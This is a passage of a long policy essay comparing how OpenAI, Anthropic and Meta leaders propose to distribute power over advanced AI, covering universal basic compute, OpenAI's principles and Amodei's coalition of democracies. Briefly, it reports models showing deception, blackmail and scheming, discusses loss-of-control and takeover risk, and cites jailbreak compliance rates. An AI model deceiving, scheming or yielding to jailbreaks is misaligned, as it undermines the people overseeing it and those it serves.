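In 2017 the founders realised how much compute they would need. In July Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", because Google had far more chips. He may have been right that a poorer laboratory would not matter, but the founders had wanted many AIs of similar strength, and less than two years later he was asking for a decisive lead.

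This would need money from investors, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which published a second collection of emails that December, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for the human-level AI it hoped to build. They feared that Musk would keep absolute control even though he said he didn't want it. He had told them that their greatest power was their freedom to leave, but they answered that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it.

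Musk's own account is less alarming. He said he expected to have control only at first, and then to share it with a board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while he was suing it, but they include criticism of Altman too. In the same message, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

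They feared that one person might come to control the developer. Free accounts for everyone on Earth would not have reassured them, because users of an AI system do not choose who runs the company that built it. They wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, even if he later decided he wanted to.

Musk left in February 2018, and that spring OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said that its primary duty was to humanity, and that it would consider its mission fulfilled even if others reached AGI with its help. It also warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. So by 2018 OpenAI had publicly promised people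 a share of the benefits, but not necessarily access to the science.

In March 2024, OpenAI described the benefits more concretely in its first reply to Musk's lawsuit. It said that it advanced its mission by building "widely-available beneficial tools", and pointed to the free version of ChatGPT.

### A coalition and a slice of compute

Altman has since made several suggestions for sharing AI, which are not always consistent. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that either democratic or authoritarian countries would shape the future of AI, and called for a coalition led by the United States. Its members would protect their models from theft, build data centres and agree on which chips and technology to export, and they might found an international body to set rules. This is closer to Amodei's position than one would expect from the arguments of 2026. "Everyone" here seems to mean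 people in friendly countries first, and others if their governments join.

In a live October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that before putting a data centre abroad, OpenAI wants to know who will run it, what work it will do, which model weights will go there and how secure they will be. He imagined a very trusted partner operating a site built "like a US embassy or US military base". The host country would get jobs, faster service and perhaps some influence, but on these terms it would not have a model it could keep running if OpenAI or Washington objected.

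In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, Sam Altman had made a more radical suggestion, "universal basic compute". Instead of a basic income, everyone would receive a share of the computing power that runs a future model, such as GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, he similarly raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, though he thought that driving down the price of AI might work just as well.

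A slice of compute would belong to the person who received it, unlike free use of ChatGPT. OpenAI sets the limits on a free account, and users can't sell or give away what they don't use. A nurse who has no use for AI could sell her slice to an engineering firm, and a million patients could pool theirs to support research into a disease that no company finds profitable. That would give ordinary people some influence over what the most powerful computers work on.

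A slice of compute differs from cash because its value depends on AI. If AI takes over much of the economy and compute stays scarce, a slice could become more valuable than any affordable basic income, and its owners would gain as wages fell. If compute becomes abundant, the slice will be worth very little. Altman predicts abundance in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

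Suppose the world divided ten gigawatts of data centre capacity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, equally among eight billion people. Each person would get about 30 watt-hours a day. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so that would be enough for nearly 90 queries, which is plenty for most people but much too little to keep an agent working all day. If compute sold for the price of electricity, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's share would bring in about a dollar, or about $110 with a hundred times as many data centres. So universal basic compute could replace an income only if AI remained expensive, in which case people who sold their share would be giving up something they might badly need.

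It is also unclear how much independence a slice would give its owner. A slice of GPT-7 would be a voucher for one company's product, and OpenAI could still decide what GPT-7 may do. A slice of general-purpose compute would give more independence, because its owner could run any model, including one with open weights. Equal slices would not guarantee lasting equality either. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many poor people sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A rule against selling would prevent this, but being able to sell a slice is one of the idea's main attractions.

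### Alignment first

*The Gentle Singularity* contains Altman's clearest plan for superintelligence. He suggests that the best path might have two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He cites social media feeds as misaligned AI, because they satisfy people's short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

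This order is more cautious than that of Zuckerberg, who treats wide use as the way to find out whether AI is aligned. But companies would hold the superintelligence during the first step, and Altman doesn't explain who would decide when it was complete. A company that sincerely believed in the plan could postpone the second step for years, and its lead might grow in the meantime.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the two steps conflict. He asks how much freedom users have if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants. Altman says users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Laws work roughly this way, so the steps can be compatible. Mowshowitz's other questions are harder. He asks how a superintelligence that no country dominates would fit with all the talk of America winning the race, and why, given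 history, anyone would expect the holders of so much power to give it up voluntarily. Altman says only that the world should start discussing the bounds soon.

In a May 2025 restructuring announcement, OpenAI said that it had to limit usage because it could not supply as much AI as people wanted, and that serving all of humanity might eventually require trillions of dollars. Altman wrote more about supply after that summer. In his September blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, he suggested that people might come to regard access to AI as a human right. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of compute, AI might discover how to cure cancer or might tutor every student on Earth. He argued that nobody would want to choose between the two, so OpenAI should build enough for both, and he hoped for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

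More compute would make such choices less painful, but someone would still have to make them, because even very large quantities run out if the uses are valuable enough. The company that builds the data centres would probably choose. Altman also told Cowen, who interviewed him that October, that he hoped to put "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody", but that booking hotels is no way to make money from "the world's smartest model". He wants OpenAI to make scientific discoveries that only the smartest model can make, and expects this to be its most important and most profitable work. On this view, the public would have a superb assistant, while OpenAI would also use its best model to make discoveries and earn money from them.

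### A close reading of "Our principles"

*Our principles*, which Altman published on 26 April 2026, is OpenAI's fullest statement of what it means by distributing power. Its most important point is the opening contrast between a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence" and people holding that power. Altman wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but he describes how they would use it and not how they would control it. They would get easy tools, lots of compute, broad latitude and falling prices. He does not promise that anyone other than OpenAI will own the models or be able to run them without the company.

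The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* makes a similar point about competition. Altman's alternative to a few powerful companies centres on end users rather than rival providers, so OpenAI can remain a central provider "while still framing itself as a vehicle for decentralization". I think this reading is basically correct, although Altman never says that he wants fewer rivals, and he does say that no lab can ensure a good future alone. But users can switch only while good competitors survive, and the principles don't commit OpenAI to helping them survive.

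Altman goes beyond access in one sentence, where he writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and egalitarian principles, and should be "not just made by AI labs". The last phrase leaves the labs some part in the decisions, and he doesn't list the decisions or describe the processes. The Decoder takes the remark as a jab at Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. If so, "democratic" might mean only that a company should let an elected government use AI as it sees fit. That would be a defensible view, but it would concentrate power in the government rather than spread it among people.

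On safety, the new principles are vaguer than the Charter. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project whose values it shared if that project came close to building AGI first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, notes that the Charter gave a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and that the new document doesn't mention stepping aside. Altman now expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems before going further. That could cover a similar situation, but he doesn't say what would start or end these periods.

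OpenAI has not formally dropped the old promise, since it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to keep publishing the Charter. It therefore has two statements of principle, and it is hard to know which it would follow in a crisis. The Charter's promise was always hard to enforce, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

The final principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI revise the others. Altman might use it, for example, to put resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI, ahead of empowerment. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. This is better than changing them quietly, but OpenAI will still make the changes, and the public might learn of them only afterwards. OpenAI also sets the default elsewhere, as when Altman says it will err on the side of caution and relax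 constraints as evidence accumulates. Many people would welcome such caution, and I would too in some cases, but it still means that a company decides how much power everyone else should have.

Altman admits that buying huge amounts of compute, building data centres around the world and taking over more of the supply chain "look weird", but defends them as the way to make AI cheap enough for all. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that the commitment against concentrated power could also be interpreted as a reaction to political pressure and the prospect of regulation, though Altman's explanation may also be true.

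Earlier that month, Desmarais reports, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" which "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he saw was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring". He had reason to think so after the quarrels of 2017. But a company that keeps the technology in its own data centre still controls it, even if everyone can use it.

### Why access might be enough

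The best defence of OpenAI is that most people want to get things done and do not much care about owning a model. OpenAI's examples from 2024 include Digital Green, an organisation that used its tools to make farming advice in Kenya and India a hundred times cheaper, and a hospital group in Rhode Island that rewrote its surgical consent forms for a sixth-grade reading level. OpenAI chose these examples itself and had every reason to pick good ones. Still, a farmer who can get advice on a sick crop gains something important, and downloadable weights would be useless to her without a suitable computer. People who can draft a contract, check a diagnosis or understand a government form are harder to cheat and push around, regardless of who runs the servers.

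Altman compares AI with electricity in a post he signed with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Tokenfeed, a commentary site, says the comparison encourages readers to see OpenAI as the power company. That seems fair, and it partly supports Altman, since electric light changed the lives of farming families who never owned a power station. But many of those American families belonged to cooperatives that owned the local lines, and elsewhere public commissions could refuse a private utility's price increases. People could rely on electricity partly because they, or someone acting for them, had a say over the supplier.

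OpenAI's other defence is iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models to the public so that society can adapt to each before the next arrives. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, a 2019 model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about publishing. He now calls that worry misplaced. He told The Atlantic, for its profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, that OpenAI could have spent five more years building in private and then produced something jaw-dropping. The public would have had no time to prepare, which he finds "deeply unpleasant to imagine".

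I find this argument persuasive against secrecy. Schools could not have worked out what to do about AI-written essays before any existed, and legislators rarely regulate well what they have never seen. But society can adapt to a model only if it has enough time before the next one, and the developer sets the pace. The public also sees only the released model, with its safeguards, not whatever the company is testing or using internally. As with Zuckerberg's promise to adjust, learning from experience works badly when the first bad experience is a catastrophe. Altman seems to accept this, since he says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and wants society to prepare defences against new pathogens in advance. He has not explained how OpenAI would recognise when it should stop learning by releasing models and solve alignment first.

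Iterative deployment also replaced the founders' original safety argument, made in 2015, that many independent AIs would restrain one another. The argument now is that people will get used to the AI that one company, or a handful, provides. That may make society more resilient, but it does little to restrain the companies.

### What would make the processes democratic?

OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 gives some idea of what it means by AI for everyone. OpenAI (2026) supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It wants Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under its proposal, a comprehensive federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.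 OpenAI is also willing to discuss public wealth funds, which might give citizens a share of AI's profits.

These are serious proposals, and a company that only wanted to look democratic could have asked for less. Under them, the public would learn more about what the labs are doing, and governments could punish some failures. But the agenda does not ask for a public body that could block a model's release. Officials can learn from testing how dangerous a model is, but if they have no power to act on the results, the company still decides whether to release it. The agenda also doesn't settle whether the federal law would be stronger or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

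We would have much better evidence if OpenAI handed over a particular decision in advance to people it did not choose and could not dismiss, such as how much compute to reserve for free users or whether to sell a model that is good at hacking. They would need to see the same test results as OpenAI's managers. At some point they would also have to decide against the company, and OpenAI would have to comply despite a significant setback, such as a late launch or a lost contract. If they always agreed with OpenAI, we could not tell whether they had any power.

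A consultation like Anthropic's on Claude's constitution would not be enough. If users voted instead, someone with three accounts could vote three times, and people without accounts would have no vote on a technology that may put them out of work.

American democratic oversight would also exclude most of the world, because most people cannot vote in American elections. The farmer in Kenya would have no say over CAISI, although she might depend on the models it tests. OpenAI says in its agenda that policymakers should begin considering international governance bodies for frontier AI. An international body with power over releases could represent her, at least through her government, but its members might well include governments that do not represent their own people.

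## Who would hold power in Anthropic's coalition of democracies?

Amodei would exclude unrepresentative governments at first. He wants democracies to build the most powerful AI together, keep the resources needed to build it from their adversaries, and admit other countries once they accept the coalition's rules. Zuckerberg and Altman both promise, with reservations, that everyone will have superintelligence, while Amodei mainly promises that the wrong people won't have it first. He is also more open than they are about wanting somebody to be ahead.

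### From entente to coalition

The idea goes back to October 2024, when Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace in the same way. Unlike in the fight against disease, both sides in a human conflict can use AI, and it may greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats most. So democracies would have to act to gain the advantage.

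He called his plan an "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the military. The coalition would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting clear, perhaps temporary, lead to achieve "robust military superiority", while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union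 collapsed that year.

Others in American security circles held similar views. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published in December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI with its allies. A month later Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

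By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the plan sounded less like a campaign and more like a club. As Amodei describes it, the coalition would work roughly like this:

1. Members share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and refuse them to adversaries.
2. They adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company doesn't face a different test in every country, and their police and intelligence agencies work together against, for example, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
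3. They defend one another with AI and against it, which means producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power, and sharing intelligence.
4. Each member rejects AI-powered repression and adopts safeguards for civil liberties at home.
5. They spread the benefits, for instance by harmonising medical approvals so that new drugs reach patients sooner, and help one another if AI causes unemployment that crosses borders.
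6. Countries outside see what they are missing, accept the standards and join, ideally until the whole world belongs.

The June essay no longer mentions scaling quickly or an eternal 1991, although the coalition is still supposed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei describes no common parliament, voting rule or court. Power would therefore stay with the national governments, and those that contribute the most chips and the best models would presumably have the most influence.

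### Why somebody has to lead

Amodei's case starts from military power. He thinks a country with powerful AI could have the kind of advantage over one three years behind that Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that nuclear weapons might not deter such a country, because its AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei admits that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Other defences, such as drones, would work only with AI of comparable strength.

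He adds that recursive self-improvement may widen any lead, so an autocracy that gets ahead could stay ahead, and its rule at home might also become permanent. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and most people are willing to be inhumane only up to a point, but AI may remove that limit.

If all this is right, it is very important that no autocracy leads. But a tie would also prevent that, so the argument does not yet show that democracies have to dominate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Lawfare), prefer something like a tie. They argue that the closer a contest for a powerful military technology is, the more sense it makes to declare a truce. If both superpowers obtain transformative AI at about the same time, the present balance of power survives. If two evenly matched rivals race, each has about an even chance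 of losing, and since the loser may be destroyed, neither should want to race. A country that is far ahead has less reason to agree to a truce, because it would be giving up a probable win.

The contest is fairly close by Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, but warns that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion to Goldstein and Salib's. It wants the United States to tighten its export controls, lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and talk to China about safety from that stronger position. It thinks this is possible because China is short of chips, and cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic gains commercially when Chinese competitors lack chips, which is a reason to check these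 figures.

Another of Amodei's objections to a tie, which he also makes to Zuckerberg's balance of power, is that several equally strong powers might each repress their own people. Goldstein and Salib's truce would do nothing to prevent that, but a lead for the democracies might not either, unless they could use it to influence what happens inside China without starting a war.

### Too few fingers on the button

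The Chinese Communist Party heads Amodei's list of threats because it combines strong AI with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He says that he has nothing against China in particular and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. Democracies come second. He compares them to an immune system, which we need to fight off autocracies but which may attack the body it protects. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third because most cannot build frontier models, though they could seize the data centres on their territory and use them to run such models. AI companies come last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, though they have expertise and daily contact with millions of users.

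The second and fourth groups on his list would run AI inside his coalition. He knows this, and devotes much of both 2026 essays to how to restrain them. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". An ordinary army needs thousands of people to cooperate, and a president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. A handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Laws such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of American soldiers as police, work partly because so many people would have to take part in breaking them.

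Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent such surveillance. The government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal. He therefore supports new legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and wants to stop agencies from buying data Americans give to private companies and analysing it in bulk.

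He finds it harder to decide on fully autonomous weapons, since they may be needed to defend a country like Ukraine. He would allow them against foreign adversaries but ban their use at home, ideally by the police as well as the army. The systems that direct them would have to respond to courts, legislators and senior officers. A legal panel might hold an off switch, or companies might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority on their own.

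An off switch is useful if the people holding it are independent and fast enough, but a drone attack may be over before a judge can review it. Training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority would avoid the delay, but in a coup or after a disputed election, people disagree about which authority is legitimate, and the weapon would have to decide based on training from a company or a ministry. Both ideas would be better than a drone that obeys anyone with the password, but they are far from a working safeguard. Amodei sets even looser limits on AI that advises governments on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", asking only for extreme care and unspecified guardrails.

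The United States, the coalition's likely leader, has not accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of AI. In February 2026, in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to support domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, according to The Singju Post (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with it. Other critics consider Anthropic too close to the state. The Decoder mentions its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the American immigration service track migrants.

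### A lawyer as good as the government's

Amodei would give individuals a right to powerful AI in one case. If a government takes action against a person or organisation, such as prosecuting or fining them, he thinks they should have AI "at least as capable as whatever the government is allowed to use" in that action. He suggests that lawmakers or courts could derive this right from due process, from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make decisions, or from the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer in criminal trials.

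This resembles Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer, but it would help in fewer disputes. Zuckerberg's tenant could use her agent against her landlord, her employer or the city, though the other side could usually buy more compute. Amodei's rule would give her no special claim against the landlord, but if the city tried to condemn her building, she would be entitled to an AI as good as the city's. He promises her equality only with the government, where inequality is probably most dangerous. She could also demand that equality in court, whereas Meta can change its free plan whenever it likes.

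Much would depend on whether "capable" covers compute as well as the model, since the city could run far more copies of the model than the tenant. Public defenders are a discouraging precedent. Defendants in the United States have long had a right to a lawyer, but often get one with too many clients to prepare properly.

A court could enforce the rule either by giving the defendant a stronger AI or by forbidding the prosecutor to use one that defendants cannot have. Under such a ban, officials who wanted to use the best models in ordinary cases would have a reason to make them available to the public. This might spread powerful AI more effectively than a general promise to do so, although an agency could respond by using a secret model earlier, when choosing whom to investigate. The right would begin only with the action itself, so it would not protect people from surveillance they never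 learned about.

### What the citizens would get

Apart from this right, Amodei says little about how much AI ordinary people inside the coalition should have. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute" (quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic sells access to its models and Amodei's proposed regulator would block only models that fail tests for particular dangers. But Sacks is right that the coalition's purpose is not to distribute AI. Its members share chips with one another's governments and companies, and the public gets the results, such as better medicines, faster growth and income support if AI takes their jobs.

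In 2024 Amodei did imagine something closer to Zuckerberg's vision, in which everyone would have a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović that dictators could not block or censor. Popović helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on the public. Amodei meant the AI for people living under repression, as help from democracies that had already won the information war. But if dissidents in an autocracy need powerful AI to resist their government, citizens of a democracy may need it too, before their government becomes autocratic. The June essay gives them laws, courts and the right to AI advice for that purpose.

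The coalition depends on those institutions, and Amodei explains why AI may weaken them. In the January essay he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the population as a whole. Governments have to listen to people who can strike, emigrate or stop paying tax. If AI does most of the work and a few fortunes run into the trillions, people lose that leverage, and he worries that this is already beginning. His remedies are progressive taxation and philanthropy, and he wants people at the forefront of the AI boom to be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Voters might still gradually lose influence in a country that followed every rule of his coalition, held elections on time and used no AI for repression.

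He suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let any one person use large amounts of compute unaccountably, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves. He also cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

### Who counts as a democracy?

The June essay begins with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then extends the coalition to countries that are less naturally aligned but will meet its standards, so a member would not strictly have to be a democracy. An oil monarchy that accepted the rules on surveillance, weapons and testing might qualify, and Amodei has good reasons to want it inside, given his worries about undemocratic countries with large data centres. But he doesn't say who would decide whether its promises were sincere.

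NATO, the last Western alliance of this kind, was not strict about democracy. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece remained a member after a military coup in 1967. The other members wanted the two countries' territory and bases, which seemed more important than their constitutions during the contest with the Soviet Union. A coalition in a hurry to stay ahead of China would be similarly tempted to admit any country that offered cheap electricity for data centres or control of an essential material. If it relaxed its standards for useful members, it would become an ordinary alliance of friends of the United States, which may still be better than nothing but would be harder to defend as a coalition of democracies.

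Expelling a member would be even harder. Amodei says that members "must have" safeguards against repression, but also that each nation keeps full authority over its affairs. These statements are consistent if the only penalty for breaking the rules is losing the benefits of membership. That would be a serious threat to a small country but almost none to the United States, because expelling it would cut the other members off from their main supplier.

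That may be too pessimistic about the allies, who control essential parts of the supply chain. Anthropic's list of the firms behind the lead in chips includes TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch could in theory refuse to supply an American government that turned AI against its own people. But American companies develop the most capable chips, the American government restricts their export, and Anthropic says American labs have the most advanced models.

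Amodei's list of things for members to share also leaves out model weights. Denmark could therefore fill its data centres with excellent chips and still depend on an American company and the US government for the best model to run on them. The Danes would have more protection than countries outside the coalition, which may be a good bargain, but they would have to use a weaker model if the United States objected to their using the best one. Allies could change this by asking for copies of the weights in exchange for the parts only they can make.

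### The race

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks that arguing over who leads misses the main danger. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, replied to Amodei's first essay within weeks and focused on the words "scaling quickly". If the West races, he argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety in order to win. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects people to build human-level AI before they know how to control it, in which case the winner would be no better off than the loser. He thinks we are more likely to get an eternal 1984, under a Big Brother who isn't human, than the eternal 1991 Amodei hoped for.

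He doubts that existing safety methods would prevent this. He thinks companies mostly train models not to say bad things, which doesn't mean the models have no harmful goals, just as teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views wouldn't change them. He also points out that supporters of the entente agree that a superhuman AI could take over, and only predict that they will keep control of theirs.

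Tegmark wants every country to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Safety standards would set numerical limits on risk, as regulators already do for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and would block anything that developers could not show to be controllable. The United States and China would each adopt such standards because neither wants its own companies to destroy it. Later they could align their standards and jointly press other countries to follow.

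The disagreement depends on two risks, that people lose control of AI and that they keep control but some of them use it to set up a lasting tyranny. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of losing control and going slowly a 10% risk. Suppose also that, if people keep control, the risk of lasting tyranny is 10% when democracies race ahead and 30% when they don't. Racing then ends badly 28% of the time and going slowly 37%, so Amodei's strategy is better. But if the risks of losing control are 50% and 15%, and the others are unchanged, racing ends badly 55% of the time and going slowly about 40%, so Tegmark is right. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone could share all of Amodei's fears about China and still reject his plan, just by being more pessimistic about controlling AI.

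Amodei is less pessimistic than Tegmark. In January he called it a mistake to think that training must produce power-hungry AI, since real models seem to have a messy mix of humanlike motives. But he also reported that models had shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and he considers the danger real. His main argument against stopping AI development is that it wouldn't work. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others soon will, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could make them keep a promise to stop.

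This has become a common view in Washington. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank nevertheless wants the administration to discuss pacing with Beijing. Amodei himself had by then asked the industry to pace frontier development.

Tegmark would say that China's leaders need no promise to avoid destroying themselves, which is true if they think that building superintelligence probably would destroy them. Leaders who trust their engineers to control it would think they could win the race, and American leaders could not easily tell which view China's leaders held. Tegmark's plan also depends on inspectors being able to recognise controllable AI before anyone builds AI that can't be controlled. He defines tool AI as AI that we can control,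 so a rule that permits only tool AI is close to a rule that permits only safe AI, and most of the difficulty lies in telling safe AI from unsafe AI.

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark since 2024. In the January essay, he wants to deny chips to autocracies to give democracies a "buffer" of a few years, in which they could build AI more carefully. Anthropic's paper similarly argues that a neck-and-neck race makes companies careless. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. This is decent evidence that American labs take more care over misuse, but it doesn't help much in judging whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

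A lead over China makes us safer only if companies use the extra time to work on safety. American companies also race against one another, and a company that took six extra months over safety would lose customers to one that didn't, however far behind China was. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. But he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected both the export controls and the regulation he proposes, and they could well accept the export controls alone. Export controls do little harm to American AI companies, while safety rules slow them down. The coalition would then have the lead that Amodei wants, but would use it to develop AI faster.

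### How it looks from outside

Other critics worry about how excluded countries would react. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for never mentioning the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response, leaving both less safe. The criticism seems fair, because a coalition that cuts off China's access to chips to achieve military superiority would look threatening to Beijing even if its members only wanted to be left alone.

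In January Amodei went further, writing that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and suggesting that autocracy might be a form of government that people can no longer accept once powerful AI exists. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, published in the Journal of Political Risk, describes his 2024 essay as a plan to defeat censorship with AI and so help democratise autocracies, which is roughly accurate. However much one may wish the Chinese people a democratic government, China's rulers would be right to see such a coalition as a danger to them, so reassurance would not help much.

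The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei rather invites the comparison, since he likens AI to nuclear weapons and once hoped for an eternal 1991. He might answer that the democracies won the Cold War and were right to want to. But they also came close to nuclear war in 1962, and afterwards both sides signed treaties with an enemy they didn't trust. In its paper, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and calls "race" a misleading word because there is no finish line. However, it expects such talks to go best when the United States has a large lead, and by the same reasoning China would want to wait until it had caught up.

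Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that the dangers don't stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan praises Amodei for asking governments to block dangerous models, but argues that a plague designed with AI would kill people in member and non-member countries alike, and that a closed group can't inspect laboratories outside it or expect outsiders to obey rules they had no part in writing. Developing countries are among the most exposed because their hospitals and computer systems are often weak, yet they appear in the plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the United Nations to start developing ways to verify what frontier developers do, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. An international body would eventually certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

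Ryan's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cover rivals as well as friends. The precedent is less egalitarian than he makes it sound, since the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids every other member to acquire them. Verification is also hard to agree on, and Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned ten years of negotiations over inspections for biological weapons. A body that includes every government would include the ones Amodei fears most, which might use their votes to protect their own programmes.

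But the two proposals are compatible to some extent. Amodei says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, and makes an exception for biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The United States could propose to China, Kenya and every other country common rules for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, without giving any of them chips.

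## Which companies let others run their models independently?

Anthropic had not published the weights of any Claude model as of August 2026. OpenAI publishes the weights of some weaker models and keeps its best ones on its own servers. Meta used to publish its best models, stopped in April 2026, and since August has published models that are good but not its best. None of the three lets others run its strongest model independently, and anyone who wants to run a nearly comparable model will probably download one from a Chinese developer.

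### What comes with the weights

A hospital that downloads a model with open weights can run it on its own machines, so patients' notes don't have to leave the building. Its staff can also train the model further on their own examples, perhaps to make it better at summarising X-ray reports.

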